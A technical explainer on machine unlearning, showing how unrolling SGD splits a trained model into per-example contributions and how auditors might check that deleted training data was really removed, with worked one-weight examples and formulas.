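# Unrolling SGD to audit whether training examples have been removed from a model

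## What it means to remove a training example from a model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a machine-learning model after training. Most large models are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant, which makes a long series of small adjustments to the model, each computed from a few examples. Unrolling SGD means writing the finished model as its starting point plus the sum of those adjustments. One can then ask which parts of the sum trace back to a given example, whether they can be removed, and how an outsider could check that they were.

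The need to remove a training example usually arises when someone asks for their data to be deleted. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reprint an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. UK Biobank was telling one of them that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers could no longer use their data. Researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on Biobank data. Deleting the participants' rows from a file is easy, but it doesn't change those classifiers.

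Companies that train on their users' data are in the same position, and some say so. Anthropic explains in *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for users of its chatbot Claude, that it removes a deleted chat from its back-end storage within 30 days and keeps it out of future training. The chat remains in models already trained and in training runs under way. LinkedIn told users, in an FAQ quoted by Fortune (2024), that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place". Some laws, including the European Union's, give people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, so the difference between deleting data from storage and removing it from a model also matters outside computer science.

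### How SGD turns examples into weights

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Given a medical scan, for example, it might return a probability for each diagnosis. Large models have billions of weights. A training example pairs an input with the right answer, and the *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model does on that example. For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

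The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Move every weight a little way against its entry and the loss falls. SGD does this over and over. At each step it takes a *minibatch* of examples (typically between 10 and 1,000, according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*), averages their gradients, and updates the weights:

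$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_t; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $b$ is the number of examples in the minibatch, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which sets the length of the step. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set, and a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at some step.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers for five epochs, or 7,812 steps, in *Unrolling SGD*, the paper that gave the subject its name. Each picture was used in five of those steps. After each step, all that remains of a picture in the model is a small change to many of the model's parameters, mixed in with the changes from every other picture.

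Subtracting the steps that used the deleted example does not generally undo its effect, as a model with a single weight shows. The model predicts $wx$, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, so the gradient is $x(wx - y)$. Training starts at $w = 0$ and uses a learning rate of 0.5 with one example per step. Alice's record is $x = 1, y = 2$ and Bob's is $x = 1, y = 4$.

- The step on Alice's record has gradient $-2$ and moves the weight from 0 to 1.
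- The step on Bob's record has gradient $1 - 4 = -3$ and moves the weight from 1 to 2.5.

Alice now wants her record removed. Her own step added 1, and subtracting it leaves 1.5. But retraining from scratch on Bob's record alone takes one step, with gradient $-4$, and ends at 2. The two results differ by 0.5 because Alice's step changed the point at which SGD computed Bob's gradient, so her record also influenced the model through his step.

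The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how much the gradient changes when the weights move. In the example it is a single number, $x^2 = 1$. The weight had moved by 1, so Bob's gradient changed by 1, and multiplying that change by the learning rate of 0.5 gives the missing 0.5. For a model with $d$ weights, the Hessian has $d \times d$ entries. If it were zero everywhere, gradients would not depend on the weights, and subtraction would be exact. In a neural network it is not zero, and thousands of training steps may follow the one that used the deleted example.

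### Why retraining is the reference

The right answer in the toy example, 2, came from training again without Alice's record. Retraining is the standard in the field, and Thudi and colleagues call it the "undisputed baseline" for exact removal. If SGD never computes a gradient on a record, the record can't affect the weights. But large training runs can take weeks, as Ginart and colleagues point out, and deletion requests keep arriving.

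Using the retrained model as the reference has a consequence that surprises people: a model can have forgotten an example completely and still get it right. A network that has seen thousands of other cats will recognise the deleted cat. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, put it in terms of *additional* knowledge, meaning whatever the model knows about the example only because it trained on it. They use a memorization score from earlier work to express this for a single example $(x_i, y_i)$ in a dataset $D$:

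$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, and $f \sim A(D)$ means a model that $A$ produces from $D$. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the score is close to zero. For a picture of a cat mislabelled as "chair", the first probability can be near one and the second near zero, since no model would predict "chair" without having trained on that picture. Removal therefore has to undo a much larger effect for the mislabelled picture.

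The score contains probabilities because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the minibatches are both random, and even with both fixed, two runs can end at different weights because floating-point rounding varies from run to run. Retraining could therefore produce a distribution of models, and any single retrained model is one draw from it. If an unlearned model lies some way from that draw, the distance may come from the removed example's remaining influence or from ordinary variation between runs. Telling these apart requires several retrained models, but unlearning is meant to avoid the computation that retraining takes.

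### Close in weights and close in outputs

One can measure how close an approximately unlearned model is to the retrained model by comparing their weights or their outputs on the same inputs. The usual measure on weights is what Thudi and colleagues call *verification error*, the Euclidean distance $\lVert w'' - w' \rVert_2$ between the unlearned model's weights $w''$ and the retrained model's weights $w'$. As this distance shrinks to zero, the two models' outputs on any fixed input also converge.

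Two models can behave identically even if their weights are far apart. For example, swapping two internal units of a neural network, along with all their connections, leaves every output the same but changes the order of the weights, so the distance between the old and new lists of weights may be large.

A short distance can also mislead. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each training record affects one weight of its own. If training starts from zero, that weight ends up non-zero when the record was in the data and stays at zero when it was not. Suppose a removal method reduces the weight from 3 to 0.001. The verification error is tiny, but anyone who reads the weights can still tell that the record was there, because models retrained without it all have exactly zero for this weight. A distance therefore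 needs to be compared with the variation between retrained models. Definitions based on distributions make this comparison automatically.

### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the examples to delete, $R$ a model retrained on $D \setminus S$, and $U$ the model that a removal procedure returns. Both $R$ and $U$ are random.

*Exact unlearning* means that $U$ and $R$ have the same distribution. Retraining achieves this trivially. Faster methods exist for simple models such as k-means clustering, and for systems whose owner split the data into shards from the start and trained a separate model on each, so that deleting an example requires retraining only one of them.

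*Approximate unlearning* aims to bring the existing model near $R$ with less computation than retraining. Common methods take gradient steps that raise the loss on the deleted examples, or train a little longer on the remaining ones. These methods have no proof that they work.

*Certified unlearning* is approximate unlearning with such a proof. For chosen numbers $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\delta \ge 0$, and for every set $T$ of possible models, it requires

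$$\Pr[U \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[R \in T] + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[R \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in T] + \delta$$

$T$ can be thought of as a yes-or-no test on the model. For every such test, the probability of a "yes" on the unlearned model must be within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the probability on a retrained model, give or take $\delta$. Roughly, $\delta$ is the probability that the factor fails to hold. Setting both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero recovers exact unlearning.

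The guarantee is much weaker when $\varepsilon$ is large. Suppose a test returns "yes" on 10% of retrained models, and $\delta = 0$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the test must return "yes" on between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models, so its result reveals little about whether a model was retrained or unlearned. If $\varepsilon = 5$, the test could return "yes" on 99% of unlearned models and the unlearning would still count as certified.

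Guo and colleagues show how to obtain this kind of certificate for linear classifiers. The owner has to plan for deletion before training by adding a random term to the loss, which shifts the final weights by a random amount. When a deletion request comes in, the owner uses the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data to calculate where the minimum would be without the record, and moves the weights there in one step. This step is exact for least-squares regression. For other losses it leaves a small error, which Guo and colleagues can bound, and the random term is large enough to hide it.

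The proof also assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) counts only a handful of methods with guarantees for non-convex ones.

Certificates also differ in what they compare the model with. Guo and colleagues compare it with the original training procedure, run on the remaining data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that *some* reference procedure, run only on the remaining data, gives nearly the same distribution. Setting all the weights to zero after every deletion request would satisfy this definition perfectly. The values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ therefore mean little unless one knows the reference procedure.

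None of these definitions comes with a test that an outsider can run. The most common test is *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. An unusually low loss on the example is one sign that it was. A valid certificate limits how accurate any such guess can be, so an attack that succeeds more often than the limit allows refutes the certificate. A failed attack is weaker evidence in the certificate's favour, because a better attack might have succeeded.

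Much recent work on language models is called unlearning but does not involve a retrained model. It aims to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, or from talking about a certain person or book. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to the shared name. They imagine a model trained on a mathematical reasoning dataset that the model's owner had no right to use. If the owner made the model refuse every question from that dataset, it would pass a simple test of forgetting but keep the general mathematical skill it had gained from the data. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but they use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour and "untraining" for removing the effect of specific examples.

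*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) is one of a small but growing number of works that question the more basic assumption that unlearning should mainly aim for likeness to a retrained model. Their doubt seems reasonable when the goal is to keep a model from doing harm. But someone who wants a record removed is asking about that record's influence, and it is hard to say what removing that influence would mean without some idea of the model that would have resulted from training without the record.

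### Who asks, who answers and who checks

Three parties have a stake in a deletion. The person requesting it can usually see only the model's outputs. The model owner has the weights, the data and any training records it kept. The auditor, perhaps a regulator or a hired expert, sees what the owner hands over or what the law can compel the owner to disclose.

Finding the examples to remove can be hard, though every definition above takes the set $S$ as given. Anthropic says that it does not link personal data gathered incidentally for training to specific individuals, and that this limits its ability to find one person's data when a request comes in.

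Once the set is known, the first question is how much the example contributed. Thudi and colleagues answer this by unrolling SGD, which they use in *Unrolling SGD* to estimate how far a model corrected with little compute is from a retrained one. The estimate is meant for an owner who knows the details of its own training run. The paper gives outsiders no procedure for checking the owner's claims.

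*Whether the contribution was removed* depends on how far the new model is, in weights or in behaviour, from models that never saw the record. An honest owner with enough computing power could settle this by retraining a few times without the record and comparing the models.

Whether the evidence can be trusted is a separate question, because the model's owner supplies most of it and saves money by doing nothing. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) treats the owner as the adversary. The owner has every checkpoint and minibatch from the original run, and wants to convince an auditor that it trained without the deleted record while leaving the model unchanged.

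## How a training run is expanded into the contributions of its examples

In the one-weight model, Alice's record had a direct effect through her own step and a knock-on effect through Bob's. Thudi and colleagues separate these two kinds of effect with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. Subtracting the direct effect takes little computation, but subtracting the knock-on effects takes a lot.

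### Two updates

Let $w_0$ be the weights at the start. They may be random, or they may come from an existing model, in which case the expansion covers only the training that follows. Write $\nabla L_i(w)$ for the gradient of minibatch $i$'s loss at weights $w$. After two updates the weights are

$$w_2 = w_0 - \eta \nabla L_0(w_0) - \eta \nabla L_1(w_1)$$

This is exact, but the last term mixes the two minibatches, because $w_1$ depends on minibatch 0. To separate them, replace the second gradient by its value at $w_0$ plus the change that the Hessian predicts for the move from $w_0$ to $w_1$:

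$$\nabla L_1(w_1) \approx \nabla L_1(w_0) + \nabla^2 L_1(w_0)\,(w_1 - w_0)$$

That move was $-\eta \nabla L_0(w_0)$. With $g_i$ and $H_i$ for the gradient and Hessian of minibatch $i$, both at $w_0$, the result is

$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta\,(g_0 + g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 g_0$$

For Alice and Bob, $g_0 = -2$, $g_1 = -4$, $H_1 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The formula gives $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$, which is where training ended. The 3 is the sum of the direct effects, and the $-0.5$ is the knock-on effect of Alice's step on Bob's. The approximation is exact here because the loss is quadratic, so its gradient changes at a constant rate.

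### Any number of updates

By the time SGD reaches step $i$, the weights have moved some distance from $w_0$. The gradient at that step is roughly $g_i$ plus $H_i$ times the distance moved, and that distance already includes every earlier knock-on effect. The corrections are therefore recursive:

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} c_i, \qquad c_i = -\eta H_i \Big( -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} c_j \Big), \qquad c_0 = 0$$

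The large bracket is the distance moved before step $i$.

The first sum contains only gradients at $w_0$, so it doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) derived the same expansion in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, while studying why SGD often does better on new data with a moderately large learning rate. They point out that, if one keeps only the first sum, an epoch of $k$ minibatches ends in the same place as one step on the whole dataset with a learning rate $k$ times as large, however the data is shuffled.

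Order matters in the second sum, because each Hessian multiplies only gradients from earlier steps. Multiplying out the recursion gives pairs such as $\eta^2 H_i g_j$ with $j$ before $i$, then triples with two Hessians and a factor $\eta^3$, and so on up to chains as long as the run. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) collects terms of this form into one expression:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} c_i = \eta^2 \sum_{i < j} H_j \Big[ \prod_{h=i+1}^{j-1} (I - \eta H_h) \Big] g_i$$

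Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $I - \eta H_h$ describes how step $h$ changes an existing displacement. The step shrinks the displacement if the loss curves upward along it and the learning rate is moderate, and stretches it if the loss curves downward. An example's effect on the weights therefore keeps changing after SGD last uses the example.

The second sum also has far more terms than the first. For Thudi and colleagues' 7,812-step runs, it includes about 30.5 million pairs of steps, not counting the longer chains.

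### Single-gradient unlearning

Suppose the example to delete is $x^*$. Each minibatch that includes it averages over $b$ examples, so $x^*$ supplies $1/b$ of that minibatch's gradient. Over $m$ epochs this happens $m$ times, and in the first sum all $m$ copies are identical, because they all use the gradient at $w_0$. The example's share of the first sum is therefore $-\frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla L(w_0; x^*)$. Single-gradient unlearning adds it back to the final weights:

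$$w'' = w_t + \frac{\eta m}{b} \nabla L(w_0; x^*)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, five epochs and minibatches of 32, the multiplier is about 0.016. The owner has to compute only one gradient, on one example, however long the run is. This requires $w_0$, or a way to regenerate it, but not the order of the data.

The formula closely resembles *gradient ascent*, which raises the loss on the deleted examples. Gradient ascent normally uses the gradient at the trained weights, and the user chooses the step size and number of steps. Single-gradient unlearning takes one step, whose size is determined by the training settings. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that one ordinary ascent step can succeed, by its own criterion and under certain assumptions, for linear models and small two-layer networks. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

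Thudi and colleagues have a theoretical reason for computing the gradient at $w_0$. They prove that, on average over data orders, a small verification error keeps the probability densities of the unlearned and retrained weights close. The proof requires a correction that depends only on $w_0$ and the data order. It also assumes that each minibatch contains one example and that rounding noise is the same with and without the removed example. But in their experiments they computed the gradient at the final weights, which is ordinary gradient ascent with a fixed step size.

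In this analysis, the retrained model starts from the same $w_0$ and uses the data in the same order, with only $x^*$ removed. With minibatches of one, removing $x^*$ skips a step. With larger minibatches, the owner must decide how to handle the missing example. If the retrained run averages over the remaining $b - 1$ examples, each gets slightly more weight than before, which the formula does not account for.

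### A three-step run in full

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$ on an example $x$. The gradient is $w - x$ and the Hessian is 1, so each step moves the weight a fixed fraction of the way towards the example. The weight starts at $w_0 = 0$, and the model trains once on the examples 10, 2 and 4, in that order, with minibatches of one and a learning rate of 0.1. The owner then has to delete the 10.

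| Example | Weight in the full run | Weight when retraining without the 10 | Gap after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 → 1 | no step | 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 1.1 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 → 1.39 | 0.2 → 0.58 | 0.81 |

The gradient of the 10 at $w_0$ is $-10$, so single-gradient unlearning adds $0.1 \times (-10) = -1$ to the final weight, giving 0.39. The retrained model's weight is 0.58, so the verification error is 0.19.

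The step on the 10 moved the weight by 1, but each later step multiplied the gap between the two runs by $1 - \eta H = 0.9$. By the end, the example's effect was $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so subtracting the full 1 removes 0.19 too much.

The second sum accounts for the whole of this gap. In the expansion, the first sum contributes $0.1 \times (10 + 2 + 4) = 1.6$. The corrections are

- $c_1 = -0.1 \times 1 = -0.1$
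- $c_2 = -0.1 \times (1.2 - 0.1) = -0.11$

and $1.6 - 0.21 = 1.39$, as it should be. Only $-0.02$ of the second sum has nothing to do with the 10. It comes from the effect of the 2 on the step for the 4, and it belongs in the retrained model too, which is at $0.6 - 0.02 = 0.58$. The other $-0.19$ involves the 10. It consists of two pairs worth $-0.1$ each, one for each later step, and a triple worth $+0.01$. An owner who also removed the two pairs would arrive at 0.59, and removing the triple as well would give 0.58 exactly.

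In a longer run, the correction can do more harm than good. If training continues for $n$ steps after the 10, the example's remaining effect is $0.9^n$, but single-gradient unlearning still subtracts 1. From the seventh of these steps onwards, the remaining effect is below one half, so the uncorrected model is closer to the retrained one. After fifty steps, the remaining effect is about 0.005, and the correction introduces an error of about 0.995. Unlike this model, a neural network has many directions along which the loss is almost flat, and a displacement in those directions can last for a long time. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether single-gradient unlearning helps a real network.

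### What the order of the examples changes

Moving the 10 to a later position leaves the first sum at 1.6 and the retrained model at 0.58, but changes the trained model:

| Order | Trained | Retrained without the 10 | After single-gradient unlearning | Verification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 4 | 1.390 | 0.58 | 0.390 | 0.190 |
| 2, 10, 4 | 1.462 | 0.58 | 0.462 | 0.118 |
| 2, 4, 10 | 1.522 | 0.58 | 0.522 | 0.058 |

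If the 10 comes last, no later step shrinks its effect. The remaining error arises because SGD computed the 10's gradient at 0.58, where the pull towards 10 is 9.42, while the correction uses the pull at 0, which is 10. If the 10 comes in the middle, both kinds of error occur.

Applying the same correction to three different models cannot bring them all to 0.58. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of this for methods that use only gradients on the examples to delete. They prove it for linear regression with more weights than data points. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and both then undergo the same gradient ascent. The gap between the models' predictions grows exponentially with the number of ascent steps, so after enough steps at most one of them can match the retrained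 model.

The one-weight example shows why the gap grows. An ascent step on the 10 from the current weight turns $w$ into $w + 0.1(w - 10) = 1.1w - 1$, so it multiplies any difference between two models by 1.1. Single-gradient unlearning subtracts the same amount from each model, which leaves the differences unchanged.

Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets in sequence, with a dataset of safety refusals in a different position each time. They then used gradient ascent and two related methods to unlearn the refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. These figures measure how fast a behaviour fades, not distance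 to a retrained model, but they show that the same procedure has very different effects on models with the same training data. The theorem does not cover methods that also use the remaining data or that prepare for deletion during training. An owner who kept the order of the minibatches has information that these local methods do not use.

Averaging over orders makes the second sum simpler. Smith and colleagues do this for its leading part, the pairs with a factor $\eta^2$, by using the fact that every order has a reverse, in which each pair of minibatches appears the other way round. In the three-step run, the leading part averages $-0.16$ over the six possible orders but ranges from $-0.08$ to $-0.24$. The average is useful for describing how SGD tends to behave, but a deletion request concerns one model, which was trained in one order.

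Some researchers choose the order of examples deliberately. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations* (2025) measures how far the running total of gradients, all computed at the weights from the start of an epoch, differs from the total that the average gradient would give. It analyses algorithms that reorder examples to keep this difference small. Such an order limits how unbalanced the second sum can become, but each example's share of the sum still remains to be removed.

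### The cost of removing the knock-on effects

Since the formula for the second sum is known, the owner could in principle subtract the deleted example's part of that as well. Thudi and colleagues argue that this would take too much computation. They count the terms in the leading part,

$$\eta^2 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} H_i \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j$$

Let $i^*$ be the step that used $x^*$. At that step, the Hessian of the minibatch containing $x^*$ multiplies $i^*$ earlier gradients, giving $i^*$ terms. At each of the $t - 1 - i^*$ later steps, a new Hessian multiplies the gradient from step $i^*$, giving one more term. The total is $t - 1$ terms, whatever the value of $i^*$. It is higher if SGD used the example in several epochs.

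Each term is a *Hessian-vector product*. Software can compute one without writing out the Hessian, by differentiating the gradient along a single direction, so memory is not the obstacle. But the product takes somewhat longer to compute than a gradient. *Rod Flow* (2026), a study of the path that gradient descent takes, puts the time at roughly two gradients. ICLR Blogposts, a site for articles on machine-learning research, published timings for three standard networks of two to three gradients with the JAX library, and four to five for two of the networks with PyTorch. Training takes $t$ gradients. With minibatches of one, removing $t - 1$ terms one at a time therefore takes at least as long as training did, and retraining would give the exact answer in that time.

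For larger minibatches, Thudi and colleagues say the computation takes $1/b$ as much compute as training, since only one of the $b$ examples in a minibatch is the deleted one. This holds for the terms in which the Hessian is for $x^*$ alone. At later steps, the Hessian is for a whole minibatch, and computing a product with it involves all $b$ examples. Most terms are of this second kind when the deleted example appeared early in the run, so most of the reduction disappears.

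On the other hand, many of the terms can be computed together. Every Hessian in the expansion is evaluated at $w_0$, so an example has the same Hessian in epoch 50 as in epoch 1. The owner can weight each example by how often it followed a use of $x^*$ and compute all the later terms in one pass over the data. A second pass, with ordinary gradients, prepares the terms in which $x^*$ came after other examples. This shortcut assumes that an example's loss doesn't depend on the other examples in its minibatch, which is false for networks with batch normalization. At the JAX timings, the two passes together take about as long as three or four epochs of training, which is most of a five-epoch run but only 3% or 4% of a hundred-epoch run. So the conclusion that the leading part takes too much computation to remove holds only for short runs.

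The shortcut fails for the longer chains because they multiply Hessians by one another, and the owner cannot pool the steps in a product as in a sum. To remove the example's share of the entire second sum, the owner would have to carry its displacement forward through every later minibatch, computing one Hessian-vector product for each. Retraining from step $i^*$ takes less computation, since it needs only one gradient for each of those minibatches, and it involves no approximation.

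### What the expansion assumes

The derivation applies to plain SGD with a constant learning rate. If the learning rate changes during training, $\eta m$ in the first sum becomes the sum of the learning rates at the steps that used the example. Momentum, a common addition to SGD, adds a fading share of earlier gradients to each update, so one gradient acts over many steps. With the usual setting of 0.9, its total weight approaches ten times its weight in the formula. Adam, which is used to train many language models, also divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. The size of an example's direct effect then depends on other examples, so even the first sum no longer splits into separate contributions.

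Data augmentation, which crops or flips pictures at random, causes a different problem. The model is never trained on quite the same picture twice, so the $m$ copies of the gradient are no longer identical, and the owner would need to know which version each step used. Thudi and colleagues switched off all of these features in their experiments. The code they started from reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, but their versions without regularization mostly stayed around 80% or below.

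The most demanding assumption is that the weights stay close to $w_0$. Thudi and colleagues focus on the leading part of the second sum because $\eta$ is usually 0.1 or less, which makes $\eta^2$ much larger than $\eta^3$. But a run of $t$ steps has about $t^2/2$ pairs and $t^3/6$ triples, so moving from pairs to triples multiplies the total by roughly $\eta t / 3$ times the curvature of the loss, and $\eta t$ can be large even if $\eta$ is small. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), which used the same expansion to study models that adapt quickly to new tasks, limits it to cases where the learning rate times the number of steps is small. Smith and colleagues need the same condition for just one epoch, and call it "an extreme approximation".

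*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) cites evidence that the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure curvature along particular directions, usually stay below 200 for networks on data such as CIFAR-10. With an eigenvalue of 200, at the upper end of that range, and a learning rate of only 0.001, each step multiplies a displacement by $1 - 0.001 \times 200 = 0.8$, so ten steps reduce it to 11% of its original size. The leading part of the expansion instead gives $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1$, which reverses the displacement at its original size. The first sum alone, on which single-gradient unlearning relies, leaves the displacement unchanged.

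## How well the expansion predicts the distance to a retrained model

Single-gradient unlearning removes an example's direct effect but leaves its indirect effects in the weights. Thudi and colleagues wanted to estimate the size of those remaining effects in a real network without retraining, so they condensed the second sum of the expansion into a formula, which they call *unlearning error*. They found that it rises and falls with verification error, the distance between the unlearned and the retrained weights. But their tests measure something narrower than removal, and the formula contains no information about the example to be deleted.

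### Why they chose distance between weights

Earlier papers judged unlearning by distances between weights, by differences between distributions of weights, or by membership inference, which made their results hard to compare. Thudi and colleagues chose verification error because they could prove that a small verification error also limits the difference between distributions.

Their lemma starts from a fixed $w_0$ and one fixed order of the data. Without rounding noise, training would end at a single point, and leaving out the deleted example would shift that point by some vector $d$. Noise spreads each end point into a cloud of possible weights. The proof assumes that the cloud has the same shape with and without the example, so the retrained model's probability density is the original density shifted by $d$. It also assumes that the density is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$, meaning that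 it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The shift then changes the density by at most $L \lVert d \rVert$ at any point. If the owner corrects the trained weights, only the distance left after the correction counts, and that is the verification error for this order. Averaging over all orders gives

$$|P''(w) - P'(w)| \le L \, \bar{v} \quad \text{for every } w$$

where $P''$ and $P'$ are the densities of the unlearned and retrained weights and $\bar{v}$ is the average verification error.

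This limits the density at single points, whereas certified unlearning concerns the probability of whole sets of models. A density gap of 0.01 across a region of volume 100 can add up to a probability of 1. Thudi and colleagues compare their bound to differential privacy, which is where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from, but concede that their assumptions rule out a strict guarantee of that kind.

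If the noise is Gaussian, the same argument gives a certificate, but only a very small verification error would satisfy it. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $s$ in every weight. Two distributions of weights whose means are a distance $v$ apart then satisfy the definition of certified unlearning with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.4\,v/s$. In a model with ten million weights, noise alone would put two runs on identical data about $4{,}500\,s$ apart. A verification error a thousand times smaller would still be $4.5\,s$, which makes $\delta$ larger than 1, so the certificate would guarantee nothing.

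Thudi and colleagues also argue the converse, that close densities imply a small average verification error. But their proof limits only the distance between the *average* unlearned weights and the *average* retrained weights. If a correction overshot by 1 in half of the orders and undershot by 1 in the other half, that distance would be zero, but the average verification error would be 1.

When the distance between two models' weights is small, the difference in their outputs is at most a constant times that distance, but the constant can be large. The reverse does not hold, since the network with reordered units has the same outputs but distant weights. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* gives the example of a model that predicts $abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is 1,000 and $x$ is 1, moving $b$ by 0.01 changes the output by 10. The same paper cites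 measurements on a 16-layer network in which the relative change in output grew almost exponentially with the size of the change in weights. The same verification error can therefore correspond to very different changes in output in two different networks.

### From the second sum to a formula

The leading part of the second sum multiplies each step's Hessian by the running total of earlier gradients, with a factor $\eta^2$ in front. Computing it requires a Hessian-vector product for every step, so Thudi and colleagues simplify. They first replace the running total before step $i$ with $i(w_t - w_0)/t$, as if the weights had moved in a straight line at a steady pace. They then use the fact that a Hessian can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value $\sigma_i$, which is the strongest curvature of the loss in any direction. Replacing each $\sigma_i$ by the average $\sigma_{avg}$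 leaves the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + (t-1)$, which equals $(t^2 - t)/2$. The result is

$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2}{t} \cdot \sigma_{avg} \cdot \frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

The second factor is the average progress per step. The third measures how quickly gradients change as the weights move, and would be zero if the loss were linear. The last is the number of pairs of steps in which an earlier step can affect a later one. One $t$ cancels, so $e$ grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the distance between the first and last weights.

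If the formula used the largest $\sigma_i$ instead of the average, it would give an upper bound on the simplified sum. Thudi and colleagues thought that bound was too loose and switched to the average, so $e$ is an estimate that can be too high or too low.

The first replacement also omits a factor of $1/\eta$. SGD moves the weights by $-\eta$ times each gradient, so the distance covered before step $i$ is $\eta$ times the running total of gradients. The total is therefore the distance divided by $\eta$, but the published derivation leaves out the division. Restoring it changes $\eta^2$ to $\eta$.

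The one-weight run on the examples 10, 2 and 4 confirms this. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the weight went from 0 to 1.39. The leading part of the second sum has size $0.01 \times (10 + 12) = 0.22$. The published formula gives 0.0139, and the version with the factor restored gives 0.139. The rest of the gap arises because the 10 came first, so the weight moved faster at the start than the steady pace the formula assumes.

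The error in the published formula does not affect comparisons between runs with the same learning rate, because it multiplies every value of $e$ by the same number. It does affect comparisons between learning rates. If an owner halves the learning rate, doubles the number of steps and ends up in the same place, the published $e$ falls by half while the corrected $e$ stays the same. An owner who relied on the published formula would therefore see an advantage in the lower learning rate that the expansion does not predict. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) tested its own removal method with step sizes from 0.005 to 0.3 and found that smaller steps ended closer to the retrained model. Both formulas would predict this for a fixed number of steps, so the result does not distinguish between them.

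The value of $e$ also cannot be read as an actual distance and can at best rank training runs. Dividing the corrected $e$ by the distance the weights moved gives $\eta \sigma_{avg} (t-1)/2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 10 and one epoch of 1,562 steps, this ratio is 78, so the knock-on effects would be 78 times as large as the whole change in the weights. The expansion stops being accurate long before the ratio gets that large, and the strongest curvature is a poor estimate of the curvature in the flatter directions in which the weights may move.

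### How they tested it

Thudi and colleagues trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each hold 60,000 small pictures, in 10 and 100 classes. They also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews on the website IMDb. Each test went as follows:

1. Train for $N$ steps, and treat the resulting weights as $w_0$.
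2. Train for $t$ more steps to reach $w_t$, and compute $e$ for this stretch.
3. Go back to $w_0$ and repeat the stretch without its first minibatch. The result serves as the retrained model.
4. Add the skipped minibatch's gradient, computed at $w_t$ and multiplied by $\eta / b$, to $w_t$. The result is the unlearned model.
5. Measure the distance between the models from steps 3 and 4, which is the verification error.

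The correlations between $e$ and verification error were high throughout:

| What varied | Model and data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $t$, with no earlier training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 |
| $t$, after 80 epochs of earlier training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 |
| Strength of a training penalty | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| Strength of a training penalty | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Strength of a training penalty | DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.998 |
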